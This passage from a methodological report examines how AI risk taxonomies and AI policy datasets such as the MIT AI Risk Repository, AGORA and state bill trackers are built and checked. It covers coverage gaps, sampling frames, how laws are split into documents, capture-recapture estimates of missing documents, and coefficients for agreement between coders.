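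Users should also record which version of the taxonomy they have. In the paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* swaps the two numbers. Anyone who matched subdomains by number when merging datasets that use different versions would mix fraud cases with cyberattacks and weapons.

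The project's best-known finding is that the average framework mentions only a third of the subdomains (8 of 24, in the version with 65 frameworks). The narrowest mentions one and the broadest 19. This is good evidence that a company shouldn't adopt a single published list and assume it covers everything. Narrow coverage isn't necessarily a flaw, since a framework about robots or catastrophic risks can reasonably leave out most subdomains.

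The figure can't show that the 24 subdomains are complete, because they come from the same frameworks they are used to assess. If all 65 frameworks omit a risk, it won't appear among the subdomains, and no framework will lose coverage for omitting it. This could easily have happened with "AI welfare and rights", which only 3 percent of the frameworks (about two documents) mention. If the search had missed those two, the taxonomy would probably have had 23 subdomains, and the average framework's coverage would have risen to about 35 percent.

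Adding more frameworks helps less than it seems to, because the frameworks aren't independent. They draw on and cite each other, and the search that found them followed citations. The 74 frameworks may therefore contain no more knowledge than a much smaller number of independent ones. Evidence of completeness has to come from other sources, such as incidents, court cases or the people affected.

### Testing for overlap

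La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used several sources of that kind. They had a language model generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do or assist with particular job tasks, and added 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from another study. They then extended an existing taxonomy until every case fit, which resulted in 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

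One study compared the wording of the category definitions to check that the categories were distinct. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity in vocabulary between two categories was 0.01. Because different words can have the same meaning, the study also used a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and found an average similarity of 0.24.

However, the average similarity can be low even when some pairs of categories are near-duplicates. Fifteen categories make 105 pairs. If five of those pairs had a similarity of 0.9 and the rest were around 0.21, the average would still be 0.24. Researchers who use this test should publish the most similar pairs and explain how coders can tell them apart.

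Categories with distinct definitions can also apply to the same event. This taxonomy separates "erroneous actions", where an agent misreads a situation or carries out a task wrongly, from "financial losses". If an agent misreads a contract and the firm loses money, both categories apply. Comparing the wording of the definitions would not reveal this overlap, because one describes what the agent did and the other describes the consequence.

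Having people use the categories is more informative. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each with three taxonomies: their own, the one they had extended, and MIT's Domain Taxonomy. Between 96 and 98 percent of the classifications succeeded with each taxonomy, but with MIT's, 52 percent of all choices went to "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That domain holds only 26 percent of the risks in MIT's own database, so this concentration is partly due to a mismatch between a general taxonomy and scenarios about agents at work. It is still a problem for a company sorting such scenarios, because a category that takes in half of them doesn't help much in deciding what to do.

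Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, report a related measure for taxonomies of software problems, the share of categories that coders use at least once. A taxonomy can get a perfect score on this measure even if half of the items fall into a single category, so researchers should also report the share of items in the largest category. Nakashima and colleagues found that taxonomies with less overlap tended to have higher agreement between coders, but the correlation was modest (0.31), and language models both rated the overlap and did the coding.

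Taxonomies with levels also need a check that each subcategory is a kind of the category above it. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025) automate this check in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*. They give a language model the description of a subcategory and have it estimate whether a sentence such as "antipasto is a type of appetizer" follows. When they damaged good taxonomies by moving categories to random places, the scores fell roughly in line with the damage.

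The same check is easy to do by hand. In the paper by Slattery and colleagues, "Governance failure" and "Competitive dynamics" come under "Socioeconomic & environmental harms". But a weak regulator and a race between companies are causes of harm rather than harms themselves. The project's website leaves "harms" out of the domain's name, which makes both placements easier to defend but the category vaguer.

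### Causes, mechanisms and harms in one list

These placements are examples of a fault that Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar find in most lists of AI risks (*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, 2026). They complain that catalogs put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Discriminatory outcomes are a harm, dataset bias is a mechanism that produces it, and lack of team diversity is a root cause. An auditor has to measure the harm, probe the mechanism and recommend a remedy for the cause, but a flat list doesn't show which is which.

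The fault can also distort counts. Suppose a homogeneous team trains a hiring tool on skewed data and the tool rejects qualified women. A coder using a flat list could record this single chain of events as three risks. A subject that researchers have analyzed in more detail would then appear more dangerous than one they have barely studied.

Slattery and colleagues had already partly addressed this criticism. They made two taxonomies because they noticed that entries such as "Diffusion of responsibility" didn't map onto narrower ones such as "Noisy Training Data". But their Domain Taxonomy still puts hazards and harms together.

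Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose an alternative with 70 subcategories, each meant to be an abstract risk with its mechanisms listed underneath. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. This clear rule for how finely to divide is a good example of basing categories on a taxonomy's purpose.

Eticas's own top level is less consistent. It places "Agentic AI", a type of technology, and "Organisational Readiness", which is closer to a cause, beside "Environmental Impact", a harm. Eticas also sells audits. It hasn't published 38 of the 70 subcategories or most of the mechanisms, so outsiders can't check whether it has applied the separation throughout. Anyone can still confirm its criticism of other lists by reading them.

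### Testing for gaps

La Malfa and colleagues also compared their 15 categories with ten established classifications. Nine of the ten fully cover discriminatory outcomes, but none fully covers operational failures or strategic failures. This supports their claim that earlier classifications neglect what happens inside organizations. However, they only looked for their own categories in the other classifications. To find gaps in their own taxonomy, they would have to check whether each category in the ten classifications fits somewhere in it.

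Using more than one source did expose a gap in the generated scenarios. None of the 8,356 fell under "Geopolitical and Security Risks", a category that exists only because the team added real incidents.

**Open labels.** Another way to look for gaps is to have a person or a language model label the material without seeing the categories. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) did this in *The AI Risk Observatory*, which uses ten risk categories to classify the annual reports of British listed companies. They gave a language model 100 passages about AI risk and told it to make up its own labels. It labelled 96 passages and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. Six themes matched existing categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones. The researchers concluded that the ten categories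 omit no major theme found in the sample.

However, the people who merged the labels had also designed the categories, so they may have seen what they expected to see. Someone who has never read the ten definitions should do the merging.

Four of the ten categories never appeared among the themes: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact and national security. This means little for the rare ones, because a theme that occurs in one passage in 100 has a 38 percent chance of being absent from 96 randomly chosen passages. It would take about 300 passages to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. The test could just as easily have missed a rare theme that the ten categories lack.

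The absence of operational failures is harder to explain. The main analysis finds this category in 24 percent of all reports from 2025, which is more than half of the reports that mention any AI risk, so it should have appeared among 96 passages. Merging may have absorbed it into a neighboring theme, or the fixed-category classifier may apply it too freely. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge that the test doesn't validate the four missing categories. Rereading the passages that the classifier marked as operational would help show which explanation is right.

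**Saturation.** Researchers who develop codes while reading can plot the number of different codes found so far against the number of documents read. When the curve flattens, further reading is adding little, and they call the material saturated. The term goes back to a 1967 book by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, as *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* recounts. That paper's method, by Guest, Namey and Chen, puts a number on it:

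new information (%) = new codes in the latest run ÷ codes in the base set × 100

A common threshold for stopping is 5 percent new information, which is reached if the first ten documents produce 40 codes and the next three add two. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian care homes, applied the method to interviews with family carers, where the number of new codes fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth. But a concern that one family in ten would raise has a 59 percent chance of being missed in five interviews. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* explains that small samples find only the most common themes.

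Saturation takes longer with varied material. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites one study of a fairly uniform group that reached saturation by the 12th interview, and another across several cultures that needed 20 to 40 interviews. Reading order also matters. A researcher who starts with 30 American bills may stop finding new categories, then find more in the first Chinese regulation. Shuffling the documents first avoids this false sign of saturation.

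Very detailed codes may never saturate, although broader ones can, according to *Big Meaning* (2025). Language models make saturation even harder to reach. *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (2024) had a model code 39 interviews and found no slowdown in new codes. This may be partly because models keep rewording the same idea, as happened with the 107 labels for 96 passages.

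The MIT taxonomy looks saturated by comparison. The version that La Malfa and colleagues tested had 23 subdomains, and the current one has 24, although the database has more than doubled since 2024. But best-fit synthesis makes this result more likely, because coders create a new category only when an entry doesn't fit an existing one, and a subdomain as broad as "Lack of capability or robustness" can fit many different entries.

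**Estimating what is still unseen.** Ecologists have a way to estimate how many species a survey missed, based on how many it found only once or twice. *STADS* (2018) adapts it to software testing, and the arithmetic would work for codes too, although this is a less established use. The version for items that are either present or absent in each sample, called Chao2, is

Ŝ = S + Q₁² ÷ (2Q₂)

where S is the number of codes found, Q₁ the number found in exactly one document and Q₂ the number found in exactly two. Suppose 30 documents contain 40 codes, of which 12 occur in one document and 6 in two. The estimate is 40 + 144 ÷ 12 = 52, so at least 12 codes probably remain undiscovered. It is a lower bound, and it holds only for documents like those in the sample.

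The calculation has to use the codes from before any were merged. Judging by the published percentages, every MIT subdomain appears in at least two frameworks, so Q₁ is zero and the formula gives exactly 24, with none missing. But people who build taxonomies rarely create a category for something they have seen only once. They merge it into a larger one, which removes the evidence that more categories remain to be found.

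## Checking which documents were collected and how they were divided

Even a complete set of categories gives misleading results if researchers apply it to the wrong documents. The *population* is every document a claim is about, such as all AI bills in US states. The *sampling frame* is the list or database researchers search for those documents, and the *inclusion rule* is the test a document must pass to enter the corpus. A count of policies means little unless the paper states all three, because readers can't tell what the researchers counted.

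The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, describes its frame and rule clearly. The frame is more than 1.4 million bills that Plural Policy has gathered from state legislatures. The rule is about 128 keyword patterns. The center tested the patterns on some 650 hand-coded bills and dropped 36 patterns that often turn up in unrelated legislation, including "bias" and "token". The tracker can still miss a bill, for instance when Plural Policy lacks the full text and the center can search only the title.

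Other organizations cover the same states but use different rules for what to include. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, defines "AI-related" broadly. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counts bills that affect industry and also gives a total from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), counts enacted laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". The Denver figure in the table comes from the center's launch announcement, *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*.

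| Source | What it counts | Introduced in 2025 | Enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI in a broad sense, including autonomous vehicles and budget items | 1,208 | 145 |
| NCSL | AI-related bills on its own list | 1,033 | – |
| Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data | Bills mainly about AI | 657 | – |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills that affect industry | 210 | 11 signed by October |
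| Stanford HAI | Final text contains "artificial intelligence" | – | 150 |

The highest count of introduced bills is almost six times the lowest. The two full-year totals for enacted laws nearly match, but they may not cover the same laws. A law on facial recognition that never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" could be on MultiState's list but not Stanford's, while a law that mentions AI once in passing could be only on Stanford's.

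A short label for the screening rule isn't enough either. Gluck and colleagues call their bills "industry-focused", but they find that 295 of NCSL's bills put obligations on industry, compared with about 160 of their own. Their list must therefore be missing at least 135 such bills. Some of these may concern elections or child sexual abuse material, which only NCSL has categories for, but readers would need the screening instructions to be sure.

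Changing the sampling frame can also change how countries rank. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched legislation from 114 countries and counted 27 AI-related laws in the United States, 20 in Russia and 4 in Japan between 2016 and 2024. The 2026 edition uses a different source, Digital Policy Alert, and adds a year. It counts 25 for the United States, 5 for Russia and 10 for Japan. Russia's new ten-year total is lower than the seven laws that the previous edition counted for 2024 alone. The new edition warns that the method has changed, but someone who compared the two charts might think Russia had repealed most of its AI laws.

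### What gets into AGORA

AGORA's screeners search official sources such as Congress.gov (the database of federal legislation), other trackers, and researchers' informal lists, so the collection has no single sampling frame. They include a document if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI.

According to Arnold and colleagues, screeners take "substantively" to exclude passing mentions and text without legal effect, such as the findings that often open a bill in Congress. They generally take "directly" to exclude laws that predate modern machine learning, however much those laws affect AI. A document doesn't have to contain the words "artificial intelligence", so rules on autonomous vehicles or synthetic media can qualify.

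The exclusion of general law leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but not guidance on how the act applies to discriminatory AI. A country's total therefore rises when an agency publishes such guidance but not when a court simply applies the act to an AI system, although people may be equally well protected in both cases.

A single screener decides whether to include each document and can consult colleagues about difficult cases. Coding gets a second reviewer but screening doesn't, even though a wrong rejection is harder to detect than a wrong code because users can't reread a document that isn't in the dataset. Arnold and colleagues hope to introduce double screening if they have the capacity. It would take less work for a second person to screen a random sample of accepted and rejected documents, and the team could publish how often the two decisions differ.

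When AGORA launched in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents (83 percent) were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The archive is now much larger, but its coverage is still uneven. The Emerging Technology Observatory says in its documentation that it aims to include all federal laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020 that meet its inclusion rule, all executive orders since then, and other agency documents of major interest. It collects documents from US states and other countries ad hoc, and warns that these are not necessarily comprehensive or representative. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the roughly 1,000 AGORA documents behind its map are predominantly American, written in English and proposed by governments, and most are federal.

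AGORA is therefore a reasonable source for studying US federal policy since 2020, but a ranking of countries by their number of AGORA documents would mostly show where the screeners had looked. Researchers should also state which version they used, because the contents keep changing. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) went from version 1.24.0 in January to version 1.30.0 in June.

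### Why finance and healthcare look neglected

Leaving out general law matters most when researchers look for gaps. Hung and colleagues did this by comparing the coverage of 14 sectors with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to MIT's 24 risks. Of their 684 documents, 415 mention national security and 392 mention public administration, but only 170 mention healthcare and 93 mention finance. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks.

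To compare coverage with vulnerability, Hung and colleagues convert each expert rating *v*, on a scale from 1 to 5, to a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtract the sector's share of the documents that mention the risk:

divergence = (*v* − 1) ÷ 4 − share

For example, finance appears in 20 percent of the documents that mention fraud and scams. Its rating is 5, so its divergence for that risk is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences. Finance has the highest score. In a second version, which is also based on how much detail the documents give, finance and healthcare have the two highest scores.

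The size of these scores means little. Finance could score zero for fraud only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, including those written for other sectors. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a sector with more coverage than its rating suggests would get a positive score. Hung and colleagues point out that most divergences are positive because of how they are calculated, and say the scores should be used only to rank sectors.

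But the ranking depends on what the corpus leaves out. The United States regulated banks and hospitals heavily long before they used AI, and much of that law still applies, so legislators may see less need for new AI laws in these sectors. Suppose 100 federal documents constrain AI in finance and another 100 constrain it in education. If 80 of the finance documents and 20 of the education documents are general laws, which AGORA excludes, AGORA could contain at most 20 documents for finance and 80 for education. Finance would look neglected because older law already covers so much of it.

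Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue, reasonably, that general law may not cover everything new about AI, so finance and healthcare still deserve a closer look.

They sometimes go further than this in their discussion, for example by concluding that some sectors lack "regulatory attention commensurate with their rated vulnerability". To support that conclusion, they would need evidence about the laws that AGORA excludes. Researchers could start with one sector and one risk, such as fraud in banking, list the general laws on it, and ask lawyers which ones would still apply if an AI system were involved.

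### One act or 23 documents

National security's large share may be partly a result of how AGORA divides laws. Its annotators split "packages", long laws with some AI provisions among unrelated material, into separate documents. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 23 AGORA documents from the 2025 act (22 sections and one subtitle). These documents can be quite narrow. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751* covers a section of the 2021 act on hiring AI professionals and software developers.

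Stanford HAI, by contrast, counts an omnibus law as one law. This probably explains much of why it counted only 25 US federal laws in ten years, while the Observatory counted 147 in just over five.

Splitting acts into sections could noticeably change the percentages that Hung and colleagues report. Congress passed six defense authorization acts in the period they studied. If each produced 23 documents, they would account for 138 of the 684 documents, and counting each act once would reduce the corpus to 552. If every defense section mentions national security and none mentions finance, national security's share would then fall from 61 to 51 percent and finance's would rise from 14 to 17 percent.

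Splitting laws into sections can also reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose country A passes eight laws that deal with AI and country B passes 12. If one of A's laws is a defense act with ten AI sections, and each section is counted separately, A's total rises to 17 and exceeds B's.

| | Country A | Country B | Defense share in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each law counts once | 8 | 12 | 1 of 8 (13 percent) |
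| Defense act split into ten | 17 | 12 | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |

Country A moves from second place to first without passing anything new. AGORA splits packages because most of their content isn't about AI, so its rule makes this problem worse for laws that are entirely about AI. The EU's AI Act has 113 articles but counts as one document because it isn't a package, while the American defense act counts as 23.

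Researchers can correct for splitting if each record identifies the law it came from, as AGORA's official names usually do. They can then publish the number of laws next to the number of records, or give each section of an act split into ten a weight of one-tenth, so that the act counts once.

### Documents, segments and passages

Researchers also have to decide how much text to code at a time. Coding whole documents suits a claim like "a third of these laws require testing", but it makes long documents more likely to receive a code. If each segment of a law has an independent 5 percent chance of requiring testing, the chance that the law gets the code is 23 percent with five segments and 92 percent with 50.

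Coding by segment, as AGORA's annotators usually do, shows where in a law each code applies, but it can separate related provisions. For example, a researcher may want to know whether laws punish developers who fail to test their systems. If each law is coded as a whole, it gets the codes for testing and for fines even if the fines are for something else. But the two codes may never occur together in a segment, because laws often put their penalties in a separate section. AGORA's annotators tag each segment without considering cross-references, so they wouldn't connect a duty in section 5 with a fine in section 20 for violating it.

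Answering this question requires a smaller unit, the passage that contains a single duty, with a field for any penalty attached to that duty. Passages are also better for measuring how much of a law concerns a subject. But they take more work to code, and coders have to agree on where each passage begins and ends.

### Bills, laws and minor provisions

A count that includes proposed bills can count the same failed proposal several times. According to MultiState, bills that hadn't passed by the end of 2025 died in 21 states and had to be reintroduced in 2026. Hung and colleagues include both proposed and enacted documents, which is acceptable for a study of attention but would not be for a study of legal obligations.

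A study also needs a rule for which date to use. One provision in their corpus took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment, so the year it is counted in depends on which of those dates the researcher chose.

The same provision illustrates the problem with giving every document equal weight. It concerns a National Weather Service fellowship program in hydrology and mentions AI as a possible research priority. Hung and colleagues count it the same as a major executive order, a limitation they acknowledge.

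Researchers can publish separate counts for statutes, executive orders, regulations and guidance, and check whether the main finding holds for each. This is more transparent than weighting documents by importance. To weight them, researchers would have to choose between measures such as the size of the penalties and the number of companies affected, and each would produce a different result.

### Estimating how many documents are missing

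Even with a clear inclusion rule, researchers will miss some documents, and checking the rejected ones is a slow way to find out how many. If the Denver tracker's patterns had missed 1,000 bills out of 1.4 million, a random sample of 1,000 rejected bills would contain, on average, fewer than one of the missed bills.

Comparing two independent lists takes much less work. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many in a second catch have marks. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applied it to literature searches.

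Suppose one team finds 60 AI laws in a country and another team, working separately, finds 50. Forty laws are on both lists. The first team therefore found 40 of the second team's 50 laws, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of all the country's AI laws, its 60 laws are 80 percent of the total, which must be 75:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of laws on both. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different laws, so there are probably about five that neither team found. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval for the total from about 70 (nothing missing) to 81. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* reports similar uncertainty for a trauma care review that had found 40 articles. The estimate was three missing articles, with an interval from zero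 to six.

Both teams must use the same inclusion rule and the same unit. If one list contains 23 sections of a defense act and the other contains the act once, most of the sections will have no match and the estimate will be far too high. The estimate also covers only documents that meet the rule, so two lists that exclude general law can't be used to estimate how much general law there is.

Trackers that copy each other make the estimate too low. Suppose the country really has 100 AI laws and the first team has found 60. The second team finds 25 on its own, 15 of which are on the first team's list, and then copies another 25 from that list. It now has 50 laws, 40 of them shared, so the formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75, which is a quarter too low. If the second team recorded where it found each law, a researcher could remove the copied ones and get the right answer, 60 × 25 ÷ 15 = 100.

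Lists of AI governance documents often copy from one another. AGORA's screeners use the trackers of the OECD and the International Association of Privacy Professionals as sources, so a large overlap with either would not be good evidence that AGORA is complete. Lists can also overlap without copying, because every team finds the EU's AI Act and teams that search only in English miss many of the same documents.

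It helps to compare lists that researchers compiled in very different ways. In *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, Airey, Spoor and colleagues compared a search of the medical database MEDLINE with a hand search of publications. To find a country's AI laws, one team could search an official database by keyword while another asked local lawyers. With three or more lists, researchers can also use statistical models that allow for dependence between sources. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011) tests such models on two medical reviews.

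Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data compared its tracker with NCSL's list and reports, as evidence of coverage, that its pipeline "captures all bills that appear in both sources". Any tracker would pass this test, since a bill that appears in both sources is in the tracker by definition. The test therefore can't reveal omissions. A count of the NCSL bills missing from the tracker would be useful.

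To calculate it, the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data would also have to match bills carefully. It describes matching them by state and bill number, but states reuse numbers. Unless the legislative session must match too, a state's Senate Bill 123 from 2023 could be matched to the same state's unrelated Senate Bill 123 from 2025. Such false matches would hide omissions and, like copying, make an estimate of the total too low.

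## Measuring agreement between coders

Two people may code the same law differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers have two or more people code the same documents independently, then calculate how well they agree. They can choose from many coefficients for this calculation. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 of them gave significantly different results for the same data. Experts disagree about which coefficients are legitimate, according to *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022).

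The choice matters most for rare codes. Suppose two coders read 100 documents and decide whether each one requires companies to report AI incidents:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Coder A: no** | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

### Five scores for one table

**Percent agreement** is the share of documents that both coders answered the same way, here (4 + 90) ÷ 100 = 0.94. It is not corrected for chance, which makes studies hard to compare, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two people guessing between two categories will agree half the time, but with three categories they will agree only a third of the time. Chance agreement also depends on how common each category is. If 95 percent of items belong to one category and both coders assign it at random at that rate,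 they will agree on 90.5 percent of items, so 90 percent agreement on such material is slightly worse than guessing.

The other four coefficients correct for chance. They can all be written as

coefficient = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate E.

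**The G index**, also called S, assumes that a guessing coder picks every category equally often. With two categories E is 0.5, so G = 2A − 1 = 0.88. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects that researchers can inflate G by adding categories that nobody uses. They can't do that with a yes-or-no code, but a coder who guessed by tossing a coin would apply this code to about 50 documents, not seven.

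**Cohen's kappa** assumes that each coder guesses at their own rate. Both coders say yes to 7 percent of the documents, so E = 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, and kappa is 0.539. If all six disagreements were documents where only coder A said yes, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.545, even though A would now apply the code more freely than B. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, since a systematic difference between coders is a sign of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio agree in principle but find that the effect is usually small.

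**Krippendorff's alpha** treats the coders as interchangeable and assumes that they guess by drawing from the pool of all their answers. It starts from disagreement. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, the formula that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives is

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the number of answers (200, two per document), d is the number of documents on which the coders disagree, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" answers. Here α = 1 − 199 × 6 ÷ (186 × 14) = 0.54.

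Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing answers and ordered scales. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if all disagreements count equally but 0.76 if disagreements between neighboring ratings count less. The ordered version would suit Hung and colleagues' three-point coverage scale, because confusing "no coverage" with "a brief mention" is a smaller error than confusing it with full coverage.

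**AC1** comes from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet assumes that coders guess on only some of the documents, choosing yes or no with equal probability, and classify the rest correctly. Nobody can observe which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the answers split between yes and no, because pure guessing would split them equally. If π is the average share of "yes" answers, the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π), or 0.26 here. Half of the guesses produce agreement, so E = 2π(1 − π) = 0.13, and AC1 is 0.93.

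| Coefficient | What it assumes about chance | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | – | 0.94 |
| AC1 | Coders toss a coin on some documents | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| G | Coders toss a coin on every document | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Alpha | Coders draw from the pool of all answers | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Kappa | Each coder guesses at their own rate | 0.87 | 0.54 |

A researcher could therefore describe the same 100 documents as showing excellent or mediocre agreement, without any error in the arithmetic.

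### The prevalence problem

Kappa and alpha are low here because the code is rare. Its *prevalence*, the share of documents to which it applies, is only about 7 percent. The next table compares three codes on which the coders disagree about six documents out of 100:

| | Common code | Rare code | Code never agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Only A yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
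| Both no | 47 | 90 | 94 |
| Percent agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| G | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| Alpha | 0.88 | 0.54 | −0.03 |

All four corrected coefficients are 0.88 for the common code. As the code becomes rarer, kappa and alpha fall below zero while AC1 rises. AC1 is highest in the last column, even though the coders never agree there that the code applies.

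Methodologists have argued about this pattern for decades. In a similar example from Gwet, two people agree on 94.4 percent of 125 cases, but Scott's pi (a close relative of alpha) is −0.03. Gwet considers a negative score plainly wrong for such high agreement. Kappa and pi treat every answer as a possible guess, including answers to the many easy cases that nobody needed to guess. In Gwet's simulations with one category at 95 percent prevalence, kappa averaged 32 to 60 percent below the true reliability, whereas AC1 was never more than about 2 percent below it.

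However, the "true" reliability in these simulations comes from Gwet's own model, which assumes that coders are either certain and correct or guess at random. A real coder who is unsure about a rare code may well leave it blank. Coders can also be certain and wrong, for example when they rely on misleading keywords.

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a score of zero should mean that the codes have no statistical relationship to the documents, because nobody can learn anything from such data. Artstein and Poesio agree that the low scores are justified, though they call them surprising. When nearly all documents lack a code, coders who can't recognize it can still agree on most documents, so a fair test is whether they agree on the few that have it. Artstein and Poesio show that when both coders use a rare code equally often, kappa is close to the share of one coder's "yes" documents that the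 other coder also marked "yes". In the table of 100 documents, that share is 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57, and subtracting a small correction (3 ÷ 93) gives a kappa of 0.54.

Krippendorff has also objected that AC1 doesn't correct for chance agreement at all. Its E of 0.13 is 1 minus the 0.87 used for kappa, so AC1 subtracts what kappa treats as chance *dis*agreement. Feng and Zhao (2016) reply in *Do Not Force Agreement* that Gwet derived the term differently, from the likelihood of guessing. They add that chance agreement should increase when a task gets harder, because coders then guess more. In their experimental and simulated data, AC1's chance term did increase with difficulty, while alpha's fell.

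The earlier example helps to decide between these measures. A coder who gets one document in ten wrong reports about 140 evaluation requirements among 1,000 documents instead of 50. Two such coders would agree on 82 percent of the documents. Their AC1 would be 0.76, close to the true reliability of 0.78 under Gwet's model, and their kappa would be 0.25. So AC1 measures what Gwet designed it to measure. But about two-thirds of each coder's "yes" labels would be wrong, and only kappa or alpha would be low enough to show a problem.

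Gwet's argument still applies when researchers compare codes. If the same two coders, with the same error rate, applied a code that fits half of the documents, their kappa would be 0.64. A lower kappa for a rare code therefore shows that the data are less useful for finding or counting documents with that code, but not that its definition is worse or that the coders were careless. Since most published claims from these datasets are counts, alpha is the better coefficient to report if readers can also see the four numbers used to calculate it.

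### AGORA's reliability test

Arnold and colleagues chose the coefficients for AGORA with this problem in mind, noting that most of their codes have very uneven distributions. Two separate pairs of coders, each with an annotator and a validator who reviewed the annotator's work, applied all 77 codes to 21 documents of various types and from various jurisdictions. They reported a "Guilford's g" (the G index) of 91.4, with codes ranging from 71.4 to 1, and an AC1 of 0.83, with codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. They described this agreement as "variable but generally substantial".

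These labels can't both be right. The general formula for a corrected coefficient can be rearranged as

coefficient = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ (1 − E)

A smaller E makes the denominator larger, so less is subtracted and the coefficient is higher. With two categories, E is always ½ for G and 2π(1 − π) for AC1, which is ½ when π is ½ and smaller otherwise. AC1 is therefore at least as high as G for every code. The same must be true of the lowest value, the average across codes, and the score for all codes pooled together. Yet the reported AC1 is lower than the reported g, both overall and for the lowest code.

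The figures labelled g are probably percent agreement, and those labelled AC1 are probably G. 71.4 percent is 15 ÷ 21, the percent agreement for a code on which the pairs agreed on 15 of the 21 documents. G for that code would be 2 × 15 ÷ 21 − 1 = 0.43, which is the lowest value reported as AC1. The overall figures fit the same pattern, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, and only the team's data could confirm it. A G of 0.714 is also possible with 21 documents if the pairs agreed on 18, but then no code could have an AC1 as low as 0.43. Or only the g label could be wrong. AC1 equals G for a code that applies to half of the documents, so this explanation would require almost all of the disagreements to involve codes like that. But in May 2024 the average AGORA document had 10.2 of the 77 codes, so the average code applied to only about 13 percent of documents.

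If the inference is right, AGORA's actual AC1 is higher than the published one. If codes were as common in the 21 documents as in the archive, pooling all the decisions into one table would give scores of about 0.91 for percent agreement, 0.89 for AC1, 0.83 for G and 0.63 for kappa. Even the kappa is probably too high, because pooling gives coders credit for knowing that some codes are common and others rare.

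A coder who left all 77 codes blank would agree with a careful coder on about 67 of them for an average document, or 87 percent, which is a useful baseline for the 91.4 percent.

### When a document has several codes

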